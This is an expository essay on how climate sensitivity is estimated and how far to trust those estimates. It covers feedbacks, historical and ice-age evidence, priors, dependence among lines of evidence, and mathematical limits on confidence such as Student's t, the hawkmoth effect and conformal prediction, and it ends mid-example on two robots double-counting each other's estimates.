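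Zaliapin and Ghil had illustrated their point with a toy model of the planet's energy balance, in which a small disturbance has a large effect only near a tipping point, such as the switch to an ice-covered Earth. Roe and Baker objected that the model put today's global temperature at 300 K instead of 288 K. In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) answered that one could easily tune the model to a realistic temperature, but that this had not been their aim.

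Zaliapin and Ghil also questioned the assumption that errors in *f* are normally distributed, which Roe and Baker had called commonplace. Sums of many independent influences do tend towards a normal distribution, but Zaliapin and Ghil saw no explanation of why *f* should be such a sum. If its distribution had a longer tail towards low values, the long upper tail in sensitivity could disappear. Roe and Armour responded that *f* is a sum of many feedbacks, and that measurements of the planet's energy budget lead to a similar shape. The second response is stronger because it does not need feedbacks from a model.

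### Would better knowledge of feedbacks help?

Roe and Baker also claimed that learning more about feedbacks would hardly narrow the range of climate sensitivity. If so, independent tests would be rather pointless.

Roe and Baker's evidence was the probability that sensitivity lies between 4.5 and 8 K. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, confirmed that this probability stays between 0.18 and 0.20 as the standard deviation of *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.20, but objected that it is a strange measure of the distribution's width. The probability is small for a very narrow distribution, because nearly all of the distribution lies below the interval, and also for a very wide one, because much of it lies outside on both sides. It must level off at some width in between, and Roe and Baker had looked at that range. By ordinary measures, the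 spread in sensitivity shrinks at least in proportion to the spread in *f*, as long as *f* is symmetric.

According to the formula, if the standard deviation of *f* falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the probability of 4.5 to 8 K stays at 18%. But the probability of more than 8 K drops from 16% to 2%, and the middle half of the distribution narrows from 2.5–5.6 K to 2.9–4.2 K.

Roe and Armour thought Hannart and colleagues went too far in dismissing Roe and Baker's analysis as a mathematical artefact, because no realistic change removes the skew, and estimates from feedbacks and from the energy budget are closely linked. They accepted that the range narrows by any measure, but pointed out that the probability of exceeding 4.5 K falls slowly. In this example it falls from 34% to 20%, and someone designing a sea wall may care more about that probability than about the width of the distribution. But at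 a standard deviation of 0.05 it would be only 5%, so good independent evidence on feedbacks would be valuable.

### Radiation in clear air

One way to get such evidence is to derive *f* from the physics of radiation, as Bjorn Stevens and Lukas Kluft did for clear air in 2023, wavelength by wavelength.

At the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly, heat escapes to space only from high, cold air. Doubling the amount of carbon dioxide widens the band of wavelengths where this happens, so the planet loses less heat. Physicists can calculate the reduction from laboratory measurements of absorption and the temperature of the air at each height.

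Water vapour limits how much extra heat a warmer planet loses to space. If relative humidity stays constant, the amount of vapour in air depends almost entirely on temperature. At wavelengths where vapour blocks heat from below, the heat that reaches space comes from the layer where the vapour overhead becomes thin. That layer rises as the planet warms but stays at nearly the same temperature, so it sends hardly any more heat to space. The planet must lose most of the extra heat at wavelengths that neither water vapour nor carbon dioxide blocks. Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, give the usual rule of thumb that carbon dioxide alone causes about 1 K of warming and water vapour doubles this to 2 K.

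This argument relies very little on complex models. The absorption is measured in the laboratory, and the link between temperature and vapour comes from thermodynamics. Constant relative humidity is an assumption, but both observations and simulations can support it. Models agree with the theory fairly well here. In the two collections that Roe and Baker used, water vapour and the change of temperature with height together contributed 0.42 and 0.31 to *f*. Without other feedbacks, these values would give sensitivities of 2.1 and 1.7 K.

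Clear air therefore gives a sensitivity of around 2 K, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about clouds. Clouds contributed an average of only 0.17 to *f* in the first collection and 0.22 in the second, but they accounted for about 63% and 88% of the variance (the squared standard deviation), respectively. Removing the uncertainty about clouds from the second collection would shrink the range within one standard deviation of the average from 2.4–4.8 K to 2.8–3.6 K.

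Radiation theory cannot supply the size of the cloud feedback, because the amount of cloud in a warmer world depends on how air moves and mixes. Researchers can observe how clouds vary with temperature today, or simulate a small region in fine detail. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues relied on both in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020). They avoided taking the size of key feedbacks from global climate models unless they could check the mechanism against other evidence. But clouds might respond differently to a century of warming than to a warm month, so they used global models to confirm that the observed behaviour carries over.

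### The warming since the nineteenth century

The historical record gives an estimate that needs no list of feedbacks. Greenhouse gases and aerosols have changed the planet's energy balance by some amount *R*. Part of this, *H*, is still heating the ocean, and the planet's warming *T* has offset the rest. Scaling up to a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a forcing of *R*₂, gives

*S* = *R*₂*T* / (*R* − *H*).

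Roe and Armour used a warming of 0.76 K, 3.7 watts for a doubling and 0.90 ± 0.55 watts for *R* − *H*, which gives a central estimate of 3.1 K. Sensitivity falls to 1.9 K if *R* − *H* is one standard deviation higher, and rises to 8.0 K if it is one standard deviation lower. Their 90% range is 1.5 to 12.1 K. Estimates based on observations therefore also have a long upper tail, because aerosols may have cancelled most of the greenhouse forcing, in which case the planet has warmed a lot in response to very little net forcing.

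Newer data have improved these figures, but the formula also assumes that the planet will keep losing the same amount of extra heat per degree of warming. That amount depends on where the ocean warms, because clouds in some regions respond strongly to warming. Climate scientists call the difference in heat loss between the observed and eventual patterns of warming the "pattern effect". Marvel and Webb used the evidence from the 2020 assessment to calculate how much it matters. If the effect is ignored, the most likely heat loss is an extra 1.53 watts per degree, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 2.6 K if doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts. Including the effect lowers the most likely heat loss to 1.0 watt per degree and raises the corresponding sensitivity to 4 K.

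Researchers cannot measure the pattern effect directly because the eventual pattern of warming has not appeared yet, so they estimate it with climate models. Marvel and Webb warn that the assessment used the set of ocean temperatures that gives the largest effect, and they think the assessment's estimate may be both too high and too certain. An expert who cites the pattern effect to defend a sensitive model may be right, but the defence relies partly on models of the same kind.

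### The last ice age

About 21,000 years ago the planet was colder, large ice sheets reflected sunlight, and the air contained less carbon dioxide. The climate had stabilised, so researchers can divide the cooling by the forcing without correcting for heat still going into the ocean. The 2020 assessment put the cooling at 5 K and the forcing at 8.4 watts per square metre. If doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre, these estimates imply 2.4 K of warming per doubling.

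Both numbers have large uncertainties. Marvel and Webb compared the assessment's evidence with a study by Tierney and colleagues, also from 2020, which found a cooling of 6.1 K and a weaker forcing. They treated both as reasonable and used the same simple equation to estimate sensitivity from each. The 90% range was 1.17 to 3.69 K with the assessment's evidence and 2.61 to 4.72 K with Tierney and colleagues'. A climate model with a sensitivity of 4.5 K would therefore pass the test only if Tierney and colleagues' evidence were used.

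Part of the disagreement here also comes from a model. Tierney and colleagues combined chemical traces in ocean sediments with a starting estimate from a single climate model. Marvel and Webb cite later work suggesting that using only one model may have made the result too cold and too certain. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, had estimated 3 ± 1 K from the same cold period and described the error as partly subjective. They considered the warming into the previous warm period less ambiguous and estimated 3 to 4 K from it.

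Feedbacks in a cold climate may also differ from those in a warm one. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) gives the example of sea ice, which can't amplify further warming once it has gone. Marvel and Webb add a term for such changes. If each degree of cooling strengthens the heat loss per degree by 0.1 watts, the central estimate of climate sensitivity from the assessment's data rises from 2.4 to 2.8 K. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* that accounting for the pattern of cooling lowers the estimate.

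Marvel and Webb tried treating all values of the extra term as equally plausible. The ice-age evidence then constrained sensitivity very little, and even an unstable climate remained possible. The evidence became informative again only when they added what scientists already believed about how feedbacks vary with temperature.

### Why the starting belief matters

In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what scientists believe before considering the evidence. Many early studies of climate sensitivity tried to avoid the influence of experts by using a prior that gave every value in some range the same probability. Annan and Hargreaves argued that this prior was itself an extreme opinion. If all values from 0 to 20 K are equally likely, sensitivity has a 70% chance of exceeding 6 K before anyone looks at the data. Even with an upper limit of 10 K, sensitivity is more than twice as likely to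 be outside 1.5–4.5 K as inside.

There is also no neutral choice of which quantity to spread the probability over. Suppose a researcher knows only that *S* is between 1.2 and 10 K. She could express her ignorance by treating all values of *S* in this range as equally likely, which gives a 45% probability that *S* is more than 6 K, or by treating all the corresponding values of *f* as equally likely, which gives 9%.

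Annan and Hargreaves preferred to start from honest expert opinion. They took a distribution based on Morgan and Keith's 1995 survey and updated it with satellite measurements of how the planet's heat loss varied with surface temperature. This gave a 90% range of 1.2–3.6 K. To check whether the result depended on the experts' views, they tried a much wider prior, with a 15% chance of more than 6 K. The range widened only to 1.3–4.2 K. They also showed that hypothetical data pointing to about 9 K would have outweighed this prior and given a range of 6.4–14.3 K.

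This approach is attractive for avoiding the feedback loop because the satellite analysis did not use a climate model and appeared more than ten years after the survey, so the experts could not have already counted it. But their opinions had come partly from models, and the check was incomplete because the wider prior still peaked at 2.5 K. It showed that the upper tail of the experts' opinion did not matter much, but it did not show this for the middle. The low result also suggests that evidence independent of models can still mislead, since short-term changes in heat loss need not match the response to lasting warming. Annan and Hargreaves later took part in the 2020 assessment, which found sensitivities below 2 K difficult to reconcile with any of its main lines of evidence.

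### Are the lines of evidence independent of each other?

The 2020 assessment combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual processes, the historical record and past climates. Its central calculation gave a two-thirds chance that climate sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 K, and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 K. Sherwood and colleagues attribute the narrower range partly to agreement among the three lines, which they judge to be largely independent.

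They write that they used global climate models in some way to interpret all three lines of evidence, so an error in those models could reinforce itself across them. They do not claim that the lines are fully independent. The table shows where models enter each argument.

| Argument | From physics | From observation | From complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback formula | Energy balance | Nothing | Usual values for the size and spread of *f*, and how *f* changes with warming |
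| Clear air | Absorption by gases, vapour in warm air | Today's temperature and humidity | Some support for constant relative humidity |
| Clouds | Basic rules of cloud formation | How clouds vary with temperature | The link from short-term to long-term changes |
| Historical warming | Energy balance | Air temperature, ocean heat | Part of the aerosol forcing, the pattern effect |
| Last ice age | Energy balance | Ice cores, sediments | Part of the forcing and cooling, the difference between cold and warm climates |

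Sherwood and colleagues did not use the spread of climate sensitivities in a model ensemble as their prior, partly because models are not independent of the historical record. They looked for uncertainties that could affect more than one line of evidence and tested how much reasonable allowances for dependence would change the result. They also considered the effect of dismissing a whole line of evidence. Across their tests of other plausible assumptions, the two-thirds range for climate sensitivity stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 K.

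That wider range looks like a sensible allowance. If the three lines were equally precise and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the true uncertainty would be about 26% larger than under independence, and a range of 2.6–3.9 K would become roughly 2.4–4.1 K. Nobody has measured this correlation, so Sherwood and colleagues had to judge it. Correlated errors also matter within one kind of evidence. Nadiga and Urban (2018), in *Dependence of Inferred Climate Sensitivity on the Discrepancy Model*, fitted a simple two-layer climate model to simulations from 21 complex ones. In most cases, the range for sensitivity was narrower when they treated each year's error as unrelated to the others.

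Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the assessment, later described a different problem, which they call "Twin Peaks". Bayes' theorem combines independent sources of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. If the historical record and the ice age favour different values, only the values in the small overlap keep much probability, so the combined range can become narrower because the sources disagree. The analyst then becomes more certain, when she should perhaps suspect that the two sources measure different things.

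With the assessment's ice-age data, allowing feedbacks to differ between cold and warm climates brings the two peaks closer together. The evidence favours this more flexible interpretation, but only by 1.33 to 1. With Tierney and colleagues' data, it favours the simpler interpretation by 1 to 0.93. The data are much too weak to decide between the two, so the result depends on which interpretation the analyst found plausible beforehand.

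Marvel and Webb's remedy is to make such choices visible. Organisers of an assessment would choose an equation for interpreting the evidence, or a weighted list of candidate equations, and experts would state their priors for each unknown. The evidence would then update everyone's priors in the same way. An expert with an extreme and very narrow prior would lose influence if the data turned out to be improbable under it.

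They also want organisers to state how much they expect studies to differ. When Marvel and Webb pooled published estimates of the ice-age cooling and allowed for real differences between studies, the 90% range was 4.8 to 5.9 K. When they assumed that all the studies estimated the same value and differed only because of their stated errors, the range shrank to 4.5 to 4.8 K. Most of the estimates came from climate model simulations, and one was the 2020 assessment's own figure, which already summarised earlier studies. A good pooling method does not by itself remove this double counting.

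A stated prior also doesn't show where the expert got it. An expert who has read the 2020 assessment will find it hard to report what she would have believed without its evidence, the same difficulty Steele and Werndl found with tuning. But once her prior is on record, others can replace it and see how much the result changes.

### Where the estimate stands

The IPCC's 2021 range of 2.5 to 4 K rests largely on the 2020 assessment, so their close agreement is hardly independent support. Marvel and Webb report that the IPCC had only medium confidence in its upper limit because not every line of evidence supported it. Sherwood and colleagues considered the last ice age the strongest evidence against more than 4.5 K, but that evidence depends heavily on choices about data and cold-climate feedbacks.

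The lower limit has more support, though not everyone accepts it. Nic Lewis reanalysed the assessment's evidence with different choices and got a median of 2.16 K and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 K. In *Climate Sensitivity*, a September 2025 post on the blog And Then There's Physics, Ken Rice argued that values between 1.5 and 2 K are not very plausible because the planet has already warmed by about 1.5 K, it has recently been gaining more than 1 watt per square metre, and the forcing has not yet reached that of doubled carbon dioxide.

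The energy-budget formula shows how strong this argument is. If the warming so far is 1.5 K, the energy imbalance is 1 watt and a doubling of CO2 produces a forcing of 4 watts, then a sensitivity of 2 K would require a forcing so far of 4 watts, as much as a full doubling. A sensitivity of 1.5 K would require 5 watts. A few unusually warm years may exaggerate the warming, but the pattern effect, if it has the expected sign, makes low values even harder to defend. This check does not depend on a model ensemble, except through any models used to estimate the forcing. It is much less useful for ruling out high sensitivities, because a forcing of 3 watts gives 3 K and 2.5 watts gives 4 K, and uncertainty about aerosols is too large to set a firm upper limit.

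Many recent attempts to narrow the range of climate sensitivity instead use an "emergent constraint", which *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* describes as a current way to reduce the uncertainty. Researchers search an ensemble of models for a feature of today's climate that tends to go with high or low sensitivity. They then measure that feature in the real world and use the relationship in the models to estimate sensitivity. The measurement is new information, but the conversion into kelvin comes from the ensemble. If all the models link the feature to sensitivity in the same wrong way, a better measurement will make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong.

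*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, June 2026) constrains sensitivity using the amount of ice relative to liquid water in clouds. If the link between that fraction and sensitivity follows from cloud physics, the result is a fairly independent check on the models. If the link comes from a pattern across an ensemble of models, only the measurement is independent, and an assessor who counts the result alongside the models' own sensitivities uses those models twice.

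## Which mathematical arguments limit confidence whatever the model says?

Four mathematical arguments limit how confident anyone should be in a model's result, and none requires knowledge of clouds or ice sheets. They concern the chance that the analysis contains a mistake, the difficulty of estimating a spread from a few results, small errors in the model's equations, and the sizes of its past errors. All four can justify a wider range, but they can't show where in the range the truth lies. Each needs at least one assumption that somebody has to judge.

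### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of the disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

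An analysis is either sound or flawed, so the total probability of a disaster is the probability that it happens and the analysis is sound, plus the probability that it happens and the analysis is flawed. Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in its analysis is one in a thousand, and the disaster would have a probability of one in a thousand if there were a flaw. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

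The chance of a flaw is probably at least one in a thousand. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Researchers estimated the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted.

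A sound analysis requires an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculations each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance of at least one failure is 2.1%. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for a nuclear test and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Checking the arithmetic would not have found this structural error.

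Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the probability that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far higher than the stated risk. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, although people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected upper limit for the risk from accelerators was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, which shows that a flawed analysis does not always understate the danger.

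The formula is most useful when the stated probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were both one in a billion, their product would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, and no plausible inputs would make the product that small.

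Correcting for the chance that an analysis is flawed changes moderate probabilities only slightly, but it can greatly increase very small ones. The 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity gave a 5% chance of more than 4.7 K. If the assessment has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a reader would put the probability at 20% in that case, the total is 6.5%. If another analysis with the same chance of a flaw gives a one in 10,000 chance of more than 8 K, and the reader would put that at 2% if the analysis were flawed, the total is 0.21%, about 21 times the stated figure. The correction could also lower a moderate probability, if the reader thought high values less likely without the analysis.

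The best objection concerns P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the analysis fails. A reader who finds a flaw returns to what she would have believed without the analysis, which need not be one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total in the original example would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what P(X | not A) should be for colliders. In climate modelling, the people best placed to estimate it are experts whose sense of what is plausible came partly from the models, so the feedback loop can affect the correction too.

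A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the arguments fail, provided they can fail separately. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, would all fail in one case in a million. But if all three rely on a theory that has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 1,000, and adding more arguments that rely on the same theory cannot reduce it further.

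### A spread estimated from five results

A few results may lie close together by luck, so their spread can understate how far off the next result could be. Statisticians have known how to correct for this since 1908, when William Gosset, writing as "Student", worked out what is now called Student's t-distribution.

Suppose *n* independent estimates come from one normal distribution with an unknown average and an unknown spread. Their average is *m* and their sample standard deviation is *s*. For a further draw *x* from the same distribution,

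*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s*√(1 + 1/*n*))

follows Student's distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for the error in *m*, and the distribution's thicker tails allow for the error in *s*.

With five estimates, a further draw has a 2.6% chance of lying more than three sample standard deviations above their average. If the analyst knew the true spread and had to estimate only the average, the chance would be 0.31%. If she knew both, it would be 0.13%. At five standard deviations, the chance is about one in 200 when the spread is estimated, but about one in 400,000 when only the average is uncertain. With 20 estimates, the chance of exceeding three sample standard deviations falls to about 0.4%.

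For example, take five invented estimates of climate sensitivity: 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6 K. Their average is 3.0 K and their sample standard deviation is 0.45 K. An analyst who treats both numbers as exact gets a 95% range of 2.1 to 3.9 K for a further draw. Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in both, gives 1.6 to 4.4 K.

The wider range is right about the true sensitivity only if the truth behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the five estimates. The method does not correct for an error that all five share. If an analyst also knows something about the spread from earlier work, the tails should be thinner, provided that work did not understate the errors.

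### Weitzman's infinite loss

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that thick tails can make standard cost-benefit analysis fail for climate change. He reasoned that nobody can learn the spread of possible outcomes precisely from limited data, so very bad outcomes keep more probability than a normal distribution would give them. Roe and Baker's feedback formula gives a separate, physical reason for a long upper tail in climate sensitivity.

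In a simplified version of the argument, suppose climate damage of size *y* reduces people's consumption to e^(−*y*) of its present level, and the loss of welfare is proportional to one divided by consumption, or e^*y*. The expected loss is the sum of e^*y* × *f*(*y*) over all possible values of *y*, where *f* is the probability density. If *f* is normal, it shrinks like e^(−*y*²/2), faster than e^*y* grows, so the expected loss is finite. Under Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom, *f* shrinks only about as fast as 1/*y*⁵, which is slower than e^*y* grows, so the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid a small extra risk. Weitzman called this his "dismal theorem".

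William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the result needs a special combination of assumptions: a thick tail, and a loss that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the simplified version, the product of loss and density is about 2 at *y* = 10 and about 1,800 at *y* = 20, so the sum depends on the most extreme values. But at *y* = 10, someone who now lives on $50 a day would already have less than a quarter of a cent. An estimate of climate damage should not depend on how much worse off that person would be with even less.

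Any upper limit on the loss makes the total finite. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that a thick tail then need not justify a stricter climate policy than a thin one. Weitzman accepted that a limit removes the infinity but replied that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. He seems right, and his argument is still a warning about sensitivity to assumptions. It is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because the thick tail comes from ignorance about the spread and would appear around any central estimate.

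### A fish pond with slightly wrong equations

Chaotic systems magnify small errors. Forecasters usually handle uncertainty about a system's starting point by running the model from many slightly different starts and reporting how often each outcome occurs. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this method can fail if the model's equations are even slightly wrong.

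Their example is an imaginary pond. The number *r* is the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value will be 4*r*(1 − *r*). With *u* standing for *r*(1 − *r*), the true equation in their example works out as

next *r* = 4*u* − 0.08*u*(1 − 4*u*).

The forecaster has the first term right but has left out the second. Over one week, the omission makes a difference of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. But small differences roughly double each week in this system, so an error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.64 by the eighth.

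Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran both equations from each. The two sets of results still overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but after eight weeks they did not overlap at all, so the forecaster gave almost no probability to what happened. When they repeated this from 2,048 random starts, the forecaster's probabilities at eight weeks were about right in only a quarter of the cases. In almost half, they were about as wrong as in the first example.

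They also imagined a casino that takes bets on the fish and sets its odds by the four-week forecasts, which had looked acceptable. The gamblers know no more than the casino, and each bets only on outcomes within a certain range of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times their original money. In the repeated trials, most casinos with £1 million in capital failed within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

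Someone who knew the equation might be wrong by 0.005 a week could add random errors of that size at each step, which would spread the forecast out and put less confidence in wrong values. But users of a real model don't know how large its structural error is. Frigg and colleagues also reject averaging over all possible models, because nobody can define that collection or say how much weight each model should get.

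The pond is unusual because the omitted term never raises the next value. The forecaster's one-week forecasts are therefore never too low, and are about 0.0025 too high on average. With accurate observations and a record of those forecasts, he could discover the bias and correct much of it, so he could do better than he appears to here. A climate modeller has no such record for a world several degrees warmer.

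### Can happen, or usually happens?

The pond example shows that a small error in a model's structure can ruin a probability forecast, but not how common this is. Philosophers call this the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, which concerns small errors in the starting point. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that they sometimes use the term loosely.

Frigg and colleagues think it probably is. They rely on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Mathematicians have shown that almost all systems of a simple two-dimensional kind are structurally stable. The result fails in more dimensions, because some systems have no stable system arbitrarily close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who use a complex model for prediction should have to show that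 the model is stable.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected to this general conclusion in 2016. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) accept that model error may sometimes destroy a forecast faster than ordinary chaos, but deny that it usually does. They also argue that a model can lack structural stability without producing large errors, and that the pond's two equations are not really close to each other.

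Their point about stability is persuasive. A pendulum without friction is structurally unstable, because any friction changes its motion from endless swinging to eventual rest. But if the real pendulum loses 0.01% of its swing each time, a model without friction will overstate the swing by only about 1% after a hundred swings. Instability means that some tiny change alters the long-term pattern, but not that most tiny changes do, or that the forecast goes wrong soon enough to matter.

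Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to produce probabilities that are useful for decisions. This conditional claim is easier to defend than a claim about what usually happens, but it leaves open how soon the limit matters in practice. The 2014 paper had already conceded that the step from instability to misleading probabilities rested on a plausibility argument, without a rigorous proof.

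How worried climate modellers should be therefore depends largely on how detailed a forecast they want, not on the mathematics alone. Frigg and colleagues mainly criticized a set of British projections that included the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They say their argument casts no doubt on human-caused warming, which basic physics and observations support. Even in the pond, the two equations gave similar distributions again after 16 and 32 weeks, when the influence of the starting point had faded. But Frigg and colleagues warn that other systems, particularly a changing climate, may not behave this way.

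For climate sensitivity, the better evidence comes from changing actual models, and it is mixed. Correcting programming errors roughly doubled the Hamburg model's sensitivity, but the well-fitting settings that Tett and colleagues found gave similar projections. A modeller can't tell in advance whether a particular change will have a large or small effect.

### Ranking past errors

If people can check a model's forecasts repeatedly, they can put a reliable range around the next one without understanding the model. This is the basis of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

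The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. If there are 20 errors and no two are the same size, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one has a 1/20 chance of being the largest. An analyst who has seen 19 errors can therefore use the next forecast plus or minus the largest of them as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value. More generally, with *n* past errors, a range based on the *k*-th smallest contains the next true value with probability *k*/(*n* + 1).

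A range set by the largest of 19 past errors has a 95% chance of containing the next true value, however bad the model is and whatever the distribution of its errors. If the largest error was 0.8 K for one model and 12 K for another, both ranges have that 95% chance, but the second is too wide to be useful. It also extends 12 K in both directions, even if the model has always been too warm, unless the analyst tracks the direction of the errors as well as their size.

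Data soon run short for rare events. A 99% range needs at least 99 past errors, and a range that misses only once in a million times needs at least 999,999. The probability is also an average over all cases. If one day in ten is extreme, a method's ranges could contain the truth on 99% of ordinary days and only 59% of extreme days and still reach 95% overall, but a flood planner cares mostly about the extreme days.

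The most serious weakness is the assumption of exchangeability, which fails if the future differs in kind from the past. If a climate model's error is always 10% of the warming, and all its tests come from periods with less than 1 K of warming, its past errors are all below 0.1 K. At 3 K of warming the error is 0.3 K, so a 95% range based on those past errors is certain to miss the true value.

Selection can also break the assumption, even when nothing about the world has changed. Suppose a group has ten models whose errors are independent and equally large on average. It tests each on 19 past cases and keeps the model with the smallest maximum error. The chance that this model's next error exceeds that maximum is 14%, not 5%, because the group chose a model whose past errors were small partly by chance. Tuning has a similar effect, because modellers can adjust settings to reduce past errors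 but not an error that hasn't happened yet. The group can avoid this problem by ranking only errors from cases it didn't use to choose or tune the model.

For climate sensitivity, there are no past errors to rank, so analysts can only rank the models themselves and treat the truth as one more member of the group. The 2 in 21 chance that the truth lies outside the range of 20 models was based on this assumption, which is much bolder than assuming that two winters' weather forecasts are exchangeable.

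### Saying less than a probability distribution

If a model's probabilities are unreliable, an analyst can make a weaker statement. Frigg and colleagues tried this in their casino by setting a minimum of 0.2 on the number used to calculate the odds of any event, so no winning bet paid more than five times the stake. This rule limited the casino's confidence, and the casino survived, but the forecast of the fish did not improve. The numbers were also no longer probabilities, because those for an event and its opposite could add up to more than 1. For example, an event with a forecast probability of 95% kept its 0.95 while its opposite rose from 0.05 to 0.2, for a total of 1.15.

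Katzav, Thompson and colleagues argue in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that scientists should give a probability distribution for the future climate only if repeated tests or extremely well-confirmed theory support it. Weather forecasts can meet this condition, but climate projections generally can't. Repeated testing also requires that the system not change much over the forecast period, which is close to the condition for conformal prediction.

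Katzav and colleagues recognise that climate scientists are unlikely to give up probability distributions soon. As a second-best option, experts could supply a distribution that reflects the diversity of opinion in the field, with a warning that it is unreliable to an unknown extent. Katzav and colleagues also criticise the IPCC for attaching labels such as "medium confidence" to its probabilities, because the labels suggest that scientists know how far to trust them.

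One alternative is to give several distributions instead of merging them. If three studies put the probability of a climate sensitivity above 4.5 K at 5%, 12% and 20%, the report would give a range of 5 to 20%. This keeps the disagreement visible, but if a flood barrier is worth building only when the probability exceeds 10%, the range doesn't settle whether to build it. The range would also be too narrow if all three studies had left out the same process.

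Katzav and colleagues prefer possibility theory. An analyst gives each outcome a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must get a 1. The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest degree in the group, not the sum. For example, she might give 1 to sensitivities between 2 and 5 K, 0.4 to higher values and 0.2 to lower ones. The possibility that the true value is outside 2–5 K is then 0.4. The 1 means that decision-makers should take every value from 2 to 5 K seriously, but it doesn't indicate which is most likely.

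This is a more honest way to describe an outcome when nobody knows how likely it is, but somebody still has to choose the degrees of possibility. Le Cozannet and colleagues chose them for sea level in 2100 under high emissions. They started from the IPCC's judgment that a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m was at least 66% likely and treated that whole range as fully possible. They gave lower degrees to values outside it, up to the limits of the published estimates. Climate models had contributed heavily to the IPCC's range, so the feedback loop could still influence which values count as fully possible.

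A rule against all single probabilities would also make it harder for users to make the many decisions that weigh money spent now against harm avoided later, because these require some idea of how likely the harm is. The rule may discard some real knowledge too, since most of the climate experts whom Millner and colleagues tested made choices that a single probability could explain.

The case for weaker statements is strongest for extreme outcomes. An assessor could have given a low probability to the ice-cliff model's first projection for Antarctica. Katzav and colleagues would rather say that it is unclear whether the possibility is serious. When the modellers lowered their estimates, the assessor would have had to revise the probability, but the weaker statement would still have been true.

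## Can shared information be removed when judgments are combined?

An assessor can avoid counting shared information twice without knowing how much her sources share, but her combined estimate may then be less precise than the sources justify. Removing a shared model's influence from the estimate itself is harder, because she has to find out what the experts have in common, and usually only they can tell her.

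### When two robots keep exchanging estimates

Two robots that share position estimates can reproduce the feedback loop within seconds. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this as circular reasoning, in which the robots take turns sending each other their estimates and each robot's program combines the incoming estimate with its own as if the two were independent.

Suppose each robot starts with an independent estimate of an object's position, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The first message raises the second robot's precision from 1 to 2, which is correct. The reply already contains the first robot's own estimate, but the program adds the 2 to the first robot's existing 1 and gets 3. The next messages produce 5, 8 and 13. After ten messages the precision is 144, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 cm. The actual typical error is about 73 cm, because neither robot has measured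 anything since the start.

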